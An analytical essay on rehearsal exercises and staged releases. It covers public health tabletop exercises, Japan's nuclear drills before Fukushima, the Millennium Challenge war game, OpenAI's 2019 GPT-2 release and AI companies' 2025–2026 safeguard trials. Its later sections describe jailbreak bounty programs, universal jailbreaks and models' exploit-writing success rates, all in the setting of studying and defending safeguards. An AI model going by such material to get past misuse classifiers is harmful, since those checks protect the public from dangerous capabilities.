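The 31 tabletop exercises come from *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007). According to Chambers and colleagues, Dausey's team advises planners to start from an issue that has caused trouble before, such as unclear responsibilities, rather than from a scenario. An AI company that followed this advice would pick a decision nobody had practised, such as withdrawing a model at a weekend, and then invent events that would force someone to make it. It would also ask a question with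 a definite answer. In one public health exercise, for example, participants had to decide whether to close the schools at that point.

Chambers and colleagues suggest keeping early information ambiguous, using the names of real organisations and having some participants fall ill in the scenario. This kind of realism does not require the elaborate equipment that added little in medical simulators.

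Donahue and Tuohy's managers described exercises in which organisers ignore such advice. The evaluators have an undisclosed ideal solution in mind and criticise the players afterwards for choosing something else. People then stay away for fear of embarrassment. Organisers simplify procedures to save time, so nobody learns how long it really takes to get anything done. Officials then announce that the exercise was a success. The managers wanted fewer exercises, each with a narrower objective.

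### Plans and lessons written for an audience

An empty exercise can still be useful to the organisation that holds it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for catastrophes such as a reactor meltdown, a huge oil spill or a nuclear war. Clarke calls many of them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that could not work but reassure the public, and the organisation itself, that somebody is in control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. The plan set out who would replace managers who died and what transport would be available, but members of Congress asked which of the survivors would be writing letters.

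Clarke thinks these plans come out of conflicting demands from regulators, local governments, courts, protest groups and consultants, and are not simply invented by powerful people to deceive everyone else. Planners often rely on a false comparison. Electricity companies have plenty of experience with storms, so they adapt their storm plans to nuclear accidents, and a danger that nobody understands begins to look like an acceptable risk. A rehearsal release depends on a similar comparison, between a model whose misuse the company can handle and one whose misuse it has never seen.

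Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for never settling whether fantasy documents do harm. In parts of the book they seem to have no effect on daily work, but towards the end Clarke argues that they make organisations less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects they do harm. Clarke is not against planning, and gives several cases in which realistic plans made a disaster less severe.

Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applied the idea to what officials write after a disaster. Birkland argues that officials often list lessons to prove that they have "done something", whether or not those lessons address the real causes. A later summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), gives two examples from after the September 11 attacks. Congress soon passed the USA Patriot Act without any real analysis,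 and the government created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it created the commission on the attacks. Birkland's example of real learning is the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely.

Birkland separates reports written for show from thorough investigations that lead nowhere because of cost, delay or opposition. The report on Cygnus was thorough, because it described Britain's weaknesses frankly. The two kinds are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because any report that changes nothing can later look as if it was written for show. Birkland gives examples but doesn't measure how common each kind is, and accepts that it is hard to test whether anyone learned from a rare event.

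Outsiders can at least ask whether anyone has used a plan. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) maps the public evidence on how well European countries have prepared for health emergencies. It coded 21 pieces of evidence on exercises and learning. Thirteen described an established mechanism, seven a completed exercise, and only one came from a real event. Countries may have better evidence that they do not publish.

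### What contacts and reassurance are worth

An exercise that tests nothing may still introduce people who will need one another later. Eden (2020) describes how practice lets American agencies work out in advance which powers and laws apply, and learn whom to call in state or local government. Participants in the exercises that Dausey and Moore ran in Asia, the Middle East and Africa listed relationships across sectors and borders among the most useful results, and many wanted more sectors to take part. A shared vocabulary also helps. In the hurricane reports that Savoia and colleagues read, agencies misunderstood one another's messages because they used terms differently.

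An easy exercise can provide all of this if the right people come and keep coming. Donahue and Tuohy consider relationships perhaps the most important benefit of exercises, but the managers in their study said that agencies often practise alone with simulated partners or send different people each time. An organiser who claims this benefit could easily check it by asking participants six months later whom they would call.

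Reassurance is harder to defend as a benefit of exercises. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* (2026) reports that participants in a full-scale exercise rated themselves 18% to 63% higher afterwards on five of six measures. They also began with higher scores than participants in an earlier exercise in the series. But these are self-ratings from only 17 people, and greater confidence is dangerous unless people have also become more competent.

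Reassuring the public can also hinder preparation. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Japanese parliament's Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission found that the country's nuclear safety advisers had been reluctant to explain why stronger emergency measures were needed. Officials had repeatedly told residents that nuclear power was safe, and the advisers feared that new precautions would alarm them.

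### Japan's nuclear drills before Fukushima

On 21 October 2010 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, led the government's annual nuclear disaster drill. *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (2010), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, describes the scenario, in which a reactor at the Hamaoka plant lost its water supply, then its cooling, and released radioactive material. After the economy minister presented him with a proposal, Kan declared a nuclear emergency, then held a video conference with the provincial governor and four mayors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan prime minister Naoto Kan participates in nuclear drill* said that few governments seemed to hold a yearly drill at such a high level.

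Less than five months later, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. According to the commission, the government took two hours to declare an emergency after the plant's operator, TEPCO, reported that the conditions for one existed. Kan was not fully aware that the declaration was a necessary first step, and the people around him failed to tell him. A teleconference system linked his office to the other organisations, but the commission found no evidence that they used it to share information.

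The drill involved the real decision-maker and a loss of cooling, and he performed the step that he later did not recognise. He had probably practised only the formalities. A minister brought him the right document at the right moment during the drill, so he never had to know what to ask for.

The commission concluded that the national drills had lost substance as they grew, and that officials held them for "cosmetic purposes". The scenarios included neither a severe accident nor an accident combined with a natural disaster, although a 2007 earthquake in Niigata had made the combination an obvious danger. The yearly drills also used SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where radioactive material will spread. Some of the people involved knew that, without data on what the reactor was releasing, its forecasts were too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones, but nobody revised the plan.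 In the accident the data never arrived, and participants said the drills had been useless.

Training did help in one place, Fukushima Prefecture, where staff had learned a step they could take on their own, much like the rescue crews after the Hurricane Pam exercise. The prefecture had lost contact with the central government, so it relied on its earlier training and ordered everyone within two kilometres of the plant to leave, half an hour before the central government ordered a three-kilometre evacuation. But the earthquake and tsunami had damaged the communication systems, and the prefecture struggled to pass its order on.

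The commission's account of what officials did in March 2011 is better supported than its judgement of why they had held the drills. A drill can become a formality without anyone intending it, if each year's organisers remove whatever went badly the year before.

Japan has since made it possible to fail its drills. The nuclear regulator grades power companies' drills, and in 2018 it gave none of TEPCO's three plants the top mark, and one the lowest, for the coordination centres that are supposed to keep the regulator informed (The Japan Times, 2018). The Cabinet Office of Japan reports that problems found in the following year's drills led the regulator to revise its emergency guide in 2020. International House of Japan (2026) finds that drills have deepened cooperation among responders, but still lists as an issue how the state would respond if an operator could not control a severe accident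 alone.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military war game, included an opponent but restricted what he could do after he won. The game cost $250 million and involved more than 13,000 troops as well as simulated forces. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) notes that the Defense Department called it a war game, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph.

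Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. Early in the game his forces sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, and the controllers restored the ships and started again. By Van Riper's account, they then overruled any move that hurt the American side. They ordered his forces to switch on their anti-aircraft radar so that the Americans could destroy it, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper had an interest in the story, but the military's own report also acknowledged that the organisers had constrained the opposing side until the outcome was scripted.

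The organisers had a reasonable defence for limiting free play. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), part of a blog history of the game, accepts that they had equipment and concepts to test and that a game of this size could not have been free play throughout. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part, and sending them home because a simulated fleet had sunk would have been wasteful.

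The command's statements afterwards are much harder to defend. According to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, its deputy commander claimed that the game had validated the concepts, which led to Van Riper's public criticism. The command never released an independent analysis. Van Riper's own analysis, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), warned that the limits on his side could affect the evaluation of the concepts. It stayed secret for more than two decades. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that the Pentagon took 11 years to answer a request for it, and then released only part.

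*Six Rules for Wargaming* argues that a single game can reveal problems but can never validate anything. An AI company would be wrongly treating an exercise as validation if it paid people to attack a safeguard, ruled out the method that worked, and then announced that the safeguard had held. The company might have a good reason to rule that method out, such as to see what else the attackers would try, but it would still have to report that the first attack succeeded.

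### Seven tests for a rehearsal

*Enhancing Public Health Preparedness* (Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues, 2005) applied 14 criteria to the design of real public health exercises. The seven tests here also cover what happens after an exercise, and they can be applied to AI releases too.

| Test | What would pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A stated objective that can be failed | The organisers write down beforehand what result would count as failure | Expert judgement |
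| Real decision-makers present | The people who would decide in an emergency make the decisions themselves | Expert judgement and case histories |
| An unscripted or hostile element | Somebody whom the organisers do not control can make the plan fail | Expert judgement and case histories |
| An evaluator who does not run the exercise | The evaluator can report a failure without the organisers' consent | Expert judgement |
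| Published findings | Outsiders can read what went wrong | Expert judgement, disputed |
| Corrective actions with owners and dates | Each action has a named person and a deadline | Data that many reports lack usable actions; judgement that owners and dates help |
| A repeat to see whether the fixes worked | The organisation tests the same task again after the change | Some comparative data |

Repeating exercises has the best support, from Agboola and colleagues' comparison of hospitals, though the comparison counted exercises and did not check whether particular fixes had worked. The data also show that corrective actions are often left unfinished, but they do not prove that formal follow-up solves this. Nobody was responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice, but the formal follow-up to Exercise Cygnus stalled too.

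Hallett favours publishing reports, but Donahue and Tuohy want the law to protect them from lawsuits and disclosure, as a US aviation scheme does for pilots who report their own mistakes in confidence. An organisation can partly meet both concerns by publishing the fault and the repair but not the name of the person who made the mistake. Similarly, an AI company could say that a jailbreak had worked without explaining how. Neither practice would stop an organisation from choosing an easy scenario, so the objective and the evaluator matter too.

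An exercise can have one useful feature and still be empty. Prime Minister Kan attended Japan's 2010 nuclear drill in person, and the Millennium Challenge war game had a very capable opponent. If serious attackers take an interest in a released AI model, it will face a real opponent without any effort by the company. The company can also easily set a failure threshold before the launch, make someone responsible for each repair and repeat the test on its next model. But it needs other people's agreement to involve government decision-makers or an evaluator who is free to publish bad news.

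## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. Researchers at the time normally published a model with the paper that described it, but OpenAI published the paper with only a model about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and hoped it would be a case study for other researchers, which made GPT-2 the first release explicitly meant as a rehearsal.

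### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, the model could continue them for a page or more. It usually took a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate online abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

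The fullest account of the decision is in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Brexit in an airport that winter and posting it for colleagues, who grew more worried. But Cameron also called the decision partly symbolic, saying that OpenAI wanted to start changing publication norms while this would still "seem like a big joke", so that the norms would be ready in five years, when they might be very important. Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating, which differs from the premise OpenAI cited in 2025, a sudden leap to AGI.

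OpenAI also wanted to act before its rivals. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related model design and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that somebody would soon release a model like GPT-2 in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

The February announcement already contained the argument about future norms, so Cameron did not invent it afterwards. This matters because people who look back on a harmless release may exaggerate how much they meant it as practice.

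### What each stage taught

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a schedule for publishing larger versions one at a time while sharing the two largest with selected partners. A version's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could write convincingly, but often needed several tries |
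| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and detecting its text was difficult |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the last, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason for publishing the full model. The larger increase had come with the 774-million version, which was already public.

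In August, OpenAI had cited another Cornell result, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped choose which samples the readers saw, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. It had never said what score would be too high, so the findings could inform its decisions but not determine them.

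The work on detection was more useful because it showed that detection alone would not be enough. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It also found that detectors improved when trained on the output of larger models. Holding back the largest model therefore slowed outsiders who wanted to build defences as well as those who wanted to misuse it.

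The evidence about misuse was weaker. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI looked for cases of misuse and found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its search covered only the smaller versions, which were less useful to a spammer than the model OpenAI was about to publish.

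Shevlane reports that OpenAI's policy team doubted its evidence, and that in April one member warned Cameron that the company had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. The schedule gave OpenAI seven more months, but a few people inside the company and four university partners still did most of the work.

### Who kept to the schedule and who did not

A staged release delays misuse only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. OpenAI knew in February that other researchers could reproduce its work and hoped that withholding the code would limit how many did.

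Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face, which was committed to open-source AI, trained its own version and announced in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work they had borrowed, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated, but followed the schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. So some companies followed a norm they disagreed with, although waiting a few months was only a small sacrifice.

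A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI cooperated only partly. In May it announced Grover, a model of similar design built to write fake news, along with detectors for such text. The team withheld the largest version from the public, but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked applicants by searching for their names online. A propagandist could probably have passed that check. In September the team published the largest version, arguing that other large models were already available.

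#### Connor Leahy's decision

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind, but he later decided not to. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth, and that this made copying it more exciting. Google had given him free computing worth about $43,000.

By the next day Leahy had a call with OpenAI staff, including Jack Clark, then its head of policy. They told him more about how propagandists might use the model, which left him less sure of his position but still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris did not think publishing GPT-2 would do much harm, but he argued that OpenAI's staged release was an early attempt to establish norms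 of caution for much more powerful systems. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private.

Leahy accepted that withholding his copy was only symbolic, because it was weaker than the smallest official version. The episode is more useful as evidence about persuasion. The public reason for withholding GPT-2 was that it was dangerous, and this argument made Leahy less confident but did not persuade him. He changed his mind when somebody presented the release as practice for greater dangers. But it took two private conversations to persuade one student, and OpenAI could not hold such conversations with everyone who had the skill to copy the model.

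#### The copies that outsiders published

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. On standard tests their copy generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing. They wanted to show that an attacker could do the same. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.

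In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. For example, a user could ask it to write in the style of an internet forum about conspiracy theories. Salesforce did not contact OpenAI's policy team either.

All these groups, including Leahy and the Grover team, had trained their models on Google's cloud hardware. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Google team behind the free computing wanted to show off its chips, which were then the easiest to train such models on, and had asked the students to publish quietly. The norm among AI laboratories had little effect on this sales team, even though Google's own research division declined to release a large chatbot the following January.

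Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious user had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2 than if OpenAI had published it in February. Companies were easier to coordinate than universities because they can stop their researchers from publishing, and because they employ lawyers, policy staff and publicists who worry about bad press.

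OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, withholding the model could hardly delay anyone, so the last two months were almost entirely a rehearsal. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to release.

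### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had shown GPT-2 to journalists before most scientists could examine it, and that year it was raising money and moving away from its original non-profit structure. One researcher joked that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points and was therefore dangerous. Shevlane points out that any laboratory would have struggled to avoid this suspicion. A laboratory that warns that its model has a new and dangerous ability is also claiming a breakthrough, and AI researchers compete for credit. Cameron said that OpenAI had expected a hostile reaction, but it could still have wanted attention.

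Another complaint was that OpenAI had shut out the people best able to study the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged OpenAI to give academics the full model, and warned that a respected laboratory could endanger the norm of open publication by breaking with it unilaterally. OpenAI responded in May with its partnerships. One of its policy staff, whom Shevlane calls Robin, argued that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government, which was a question for disinformation experts.

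Robin's distinction is reasonable, but the partnerships were too small and restrictive to satisfy the researchers, and this led to some of the copies that undermined OpenAI's caution. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered his colleagues a way to query one of the larger versions, but not the largest, and would not give them the weights or let them change how the model chose its words. They decided they could not do their research on those terms and built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access.

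OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, and their research needed its approval. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that outside auditors examine a model during its staged release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

Critics also thought the evidence of danger was weak. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the research group fast.ai's website that set out the case for release, noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. That is a good reason to consider misuse, but it does not show that GPT-2 was dangerous enough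 to withhold.

#### Jack Clark's retrospective

Clark (2024) conceded much of this last criticism in the newsletter *Import AI 375*. All the misuses that OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later, with better models and less seriously than it had feared. OpenAI had tested how people responded to synthetic news but had not, for instance, run any experiment on impersonation, which made its warnings harder to trust. It had also failed to foresee the mass production of poor-quality text to make money, which Clark considered probably the most disruptive use.

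Clark thinks part of the mistake was imagining an "evil OpenAI", an attacker with the skills and resources of a leading laboratory. Few such attackers exist, and much of the abuse came only after companies had built very simple interfaces. But someone had put a simple interface to GPT-2 online in May 2019 without any known wave of abuse, so the model's quality must have mattered too.

Clark also suspects that the slow release led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account of the myth around GPT-2 supports this. Even the first copy arrived later than an immediate release would have, so the delay that Shevlane measured was still real. But the extra copies may have taught more people how to build such models, in which case the slow release could have sped up the spread of the next generation.

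Helping to run the staged release made Clark more sceptical of strict policies based on confident forecasts, including licences for AI developers. He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future. One was for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society, as the original GPT-2 announcement had recommended. He was working at Anthropic by then, and AI companies have an interest in avoiding licences, but he was also criticising his own past decisions.

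### What lasted

#### The Partnership on AI

The most direct successor to the GPT-2 release was a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. The project began with a dinner that the Partnership and OpenAI held for researchers and managers a few weeks after the announcement. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. But according to one of the Partnership's staff, a leader from a major laboratory left keen to explore adding such a check. OpenAI began a formal collaboration with the Partnership in June, and said in November that it would continue the work through the project.

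The project produced a list of questions for researchers to answer before publishing. For one question, researchers imagine regretting the publication a year later and explain what went wrong. Salesforce used an early version of the list before it released CTRL, but answered the questions privately and refused to show Shevlane the answers. In its paper, Salesforce described the process as a review by experts at the Partnership that drew on values from across society. But the Partnership's staff had not recommended releasing the model, and nobody had consulted its member organisations.

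OpenAI's rehearsal clearly helped bring the project about, since OpenAI had raised the subject and took part from the start. It is much less clear whether the project changed what anyone published. In the best-documented case, a company went through the questions and then published a model that undercut the staged release.

#### Access through an interface

From June 2020, OpenAI sold structured access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through a programming interface instead of publishing its weights. It vetted the developers who built products on the model. Researchers could study GPT-3 without holding a copy, which eased the conflict that had led to Grover. Robin told Shevlane that the interface was a way of following up "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

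OpenAI might well have built the interface even without its experience with GPT-2. The interface began as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers and became a product after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company, and other firms already sold AI in this way. The experience with GPT-2 more plausibly affected how OpenAI used the interface to prevent misuse than whether it built one. Even for that effect, the evidence is mainly the word of staff who had worked on both releases.

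GPT-3 stayed out of public hands for much longer than GPT-2, mainly because it was expensive. Training it took more than 100 times as much computation, spread over many machines. About two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had published an equivalent. Shevlane attributes this to the model's scale, which left far fewer groups for OpenAI to worry about. A high price may therefore make a norm appear to work even if it would fail for a model that was cheap to copy.

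Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other companies also held back large language models in 2019 and 2020. Cameron believed that OpenAI had made them fear bad publicity, and attributed Microsoft's decision specifically to concerns about text generation. But Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved, and companies also have commercial reasons to withhold valuable models. Facebook withheld a poker-playing system in July 2019 because people could have used it to cheat online, a reason that did not depend on GPT-2's example. OpenAI's influence on Hugging Face and AI21 is much better documented, because both said publicly at the time that they were following OpenAI.

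#### Open weights

Leahy's later career shows that the norm was far from settled. He became a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open copy of GPT-3. By the end of 2020 the group had almost given up for lack of hardware, when a cloud company, CoreWeave, offered the use of its chips. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, about 13 times the size of the GPT-2 that Leahy had agreed to withhold.

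Leahy still worried about dangerous AI. He thought that OpenAI had taken a great risk by showing how well larger models worked, and that researchers without much money needed to study an open model to make future ones safe. In 2019 he had accepted that people should be free to delay a release without ridicule. That principle left open which models to withhold and for how long, and two years later he decided to release a much more capable model.

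Stability AI tried a form of staged release with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering access through its own computers before it published the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to Solaiman. Other developers published weights without a comparable schedule, and by 2024, as Willison noted, models much larger than GPT-2 were openly available. Staged release remained an option for companies that wanted to be careful, but researchers never generally came to expect it of one another.

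### GPT-2 and the seven tests

The release passes some of the tests for a useful rehearsal easily and fails others.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stated objective that can be failed | Mostly failed | OpenAI stated its aims, but no result that would count as failure |
| Real decision-makers present | Passed for OpenAI, failed for governments | OpenAI's staff made real decisions, but no government agency had a part to play |
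| An unscripted or hostile element | Passed | Students and rival laboratories acted as they wished |
| An evaluator who does not run the exercise | Partly passed | OpenAI approved its partners' research; Shevlane studied the release independently |
| Published findings | Passed | OpenAI reported on each stage, including the problems with coordination |
| Corrective actions with owners and dates | Mostly failed | The Partnership took up publication norms, but OpenAI listed no repairs with deadlines |
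| A repeat to see whether the fixes worked | Partly passed | OpenAI staged a later model and changed how researchers got access |

OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change its plans. This was a condition of sorts, but outsiders could not have told whether OpenAI had met it. A clearer objective would have been, for example, for OpenAI to finish its research before any other group published a full-size copy. The rehearsal would have failed by that standard in August, and OpenAI would have had to explain why.

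The lack of a government role is a more serious gap. OpenAI asked governments to monitor AI in February and testified to Congress about synthetic media in June, but neither step required an official to receive a warning and decide what to do. Government therefore got no practice in responding to a danger from the release, though OpenAI got practice in explaining one.

The findings about coordination were the most valuable, because OpenAI could not have obtained them from a tabletop exercise with its own staff. It learned that it did not know whom to contact at other organisations about an unreleased model, and that there was no agreed process for such conversations. OpenAI published both problems, but only in a footnote, and did not name anyone to fix them. A list of contacts at the main laboratories would have been an easy fix, though it would not have included the Brown students, who had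 written to OpenAI themselves.

OpenAI repeated part of the exercise in 2021, when it staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Robin said that the early stages revealed a use the company had not foreseen, steering other programs to generate pictures. Staging had again taught OpenAI something about its own model, but neither CLIP nor GPT-3 tested whether the company could now persuade outsiders to wait when they could cheaply build the same thing. That part of the 2019 rehearsal had gone worst.

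## Testing safeguards on weaker models, 2025 to 2026

With GPT-2, OpenAI practised holding a model back. By 2025 the leading companies were selling access to their models without releasing the weights, so they needed to practise letting the public use a powerful model while stopping the few people who would misuse it. That year Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger protections to models that might not have needed them. In April 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.7, partly to test safeguards for a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Less than eight weeks later it released a model of that more dangerous class to the public. It does not appear to have published what it learned in between.

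### Protections applied before anyone knew they were needed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protections to its abilities. One threshold is the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches this threshold, or Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below it, the policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

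Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the capability threshold to go without AI Safety Level 3 protections. After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to give its next most advanced model the protections whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start improving them early. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still did not know whether the model had reached the threshold. It expected the first version of the protections to have faults and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug."

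Anthropic did some of its practice before the launch, by testing the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them. It worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws. Outsiders could earn money by finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a dangerous field. This and other testing revealed a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to block them. It then moved the scheme to Opus 4.

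Anthropic also learned from the security half of ASL-3, which included limits on how fast data could leave its computers. A large model's weights are big files, so such limits would make theft slower and easier to notice. To set them, staff had to find out how data was already leaving. Anthropic reported that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, a benefit that did not depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

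OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. In one test, the agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the biological literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who tried the agent thought it could greatly speed up a trained researcher, but they also found errors that could delay a less experienced person by months.

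OpenAI treated the agent as High anyway, reasoning that recent gains in capability might each look minor but could together move a model across the threshold. This is a good argument for starting early, because a company that waits for one decisive result may never get it. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers.

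Neither release was purely a rehearsal, since neither company could be sure its model was harmless. Anthropic gave practice as one of its reasons, but OpenAI cited uncertainty about the risk. The 2026 case is a clearer example of rehearsal because Anthropic had already built the more dangerous model and chose a weaker one for the trial.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) better than all but the most skilled people. In one test, Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

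Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution was probably justified. Several maintainers of widely used software had recently reported a sharp rise in real flaws found with AI. Willison also noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, a complaint people had made about GPT-2 as well.

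Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also set out a plan for a rehearsal. The company wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but first needed safeguards that would block their most dangerous outputs. It would launch the safeguards with an upcoming Opus model to refine them where a failure would do less harm.

Opus 4.7 followed nine days later, with safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had no such safeguards, so they were new to many customers. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking abilities while leaving its other abilities intact. This made the release safer but the trial harder to interpret, because serious attackers have less reason to try to get past the safeguards on a weaker model.

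Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to release Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported that users had been complaining for weeks that Opus 4.6 had got worse. Anthropic would probably have released an upgrade that spring even without a plan to test safeguards.

The release of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May was a second round of practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests with safeguards off, and about as well with them on. It was still far behind Mythos Preview.

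On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release of a stronger model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. It called making them both strong and precise enough a major challenge. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public and said the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

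A week is too short to build such a system, so the statement of 2 June was probably either out of date or based on a very strict definition of "finished". The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for strong but imprecise safeguards. At the launch, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it had accepted this to release the model quickly. It had reason to hurry because it expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

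Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed that Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 therefore kept the public from using abilities the company considered too dangerous for general use. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that if people could easily jailbreak Fable, the public release might create a national security risk. If the safeguards on Opus 4.7 had failed completely, attackers would have gained a much weaker model than Fable 5.

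### How the classifiers work

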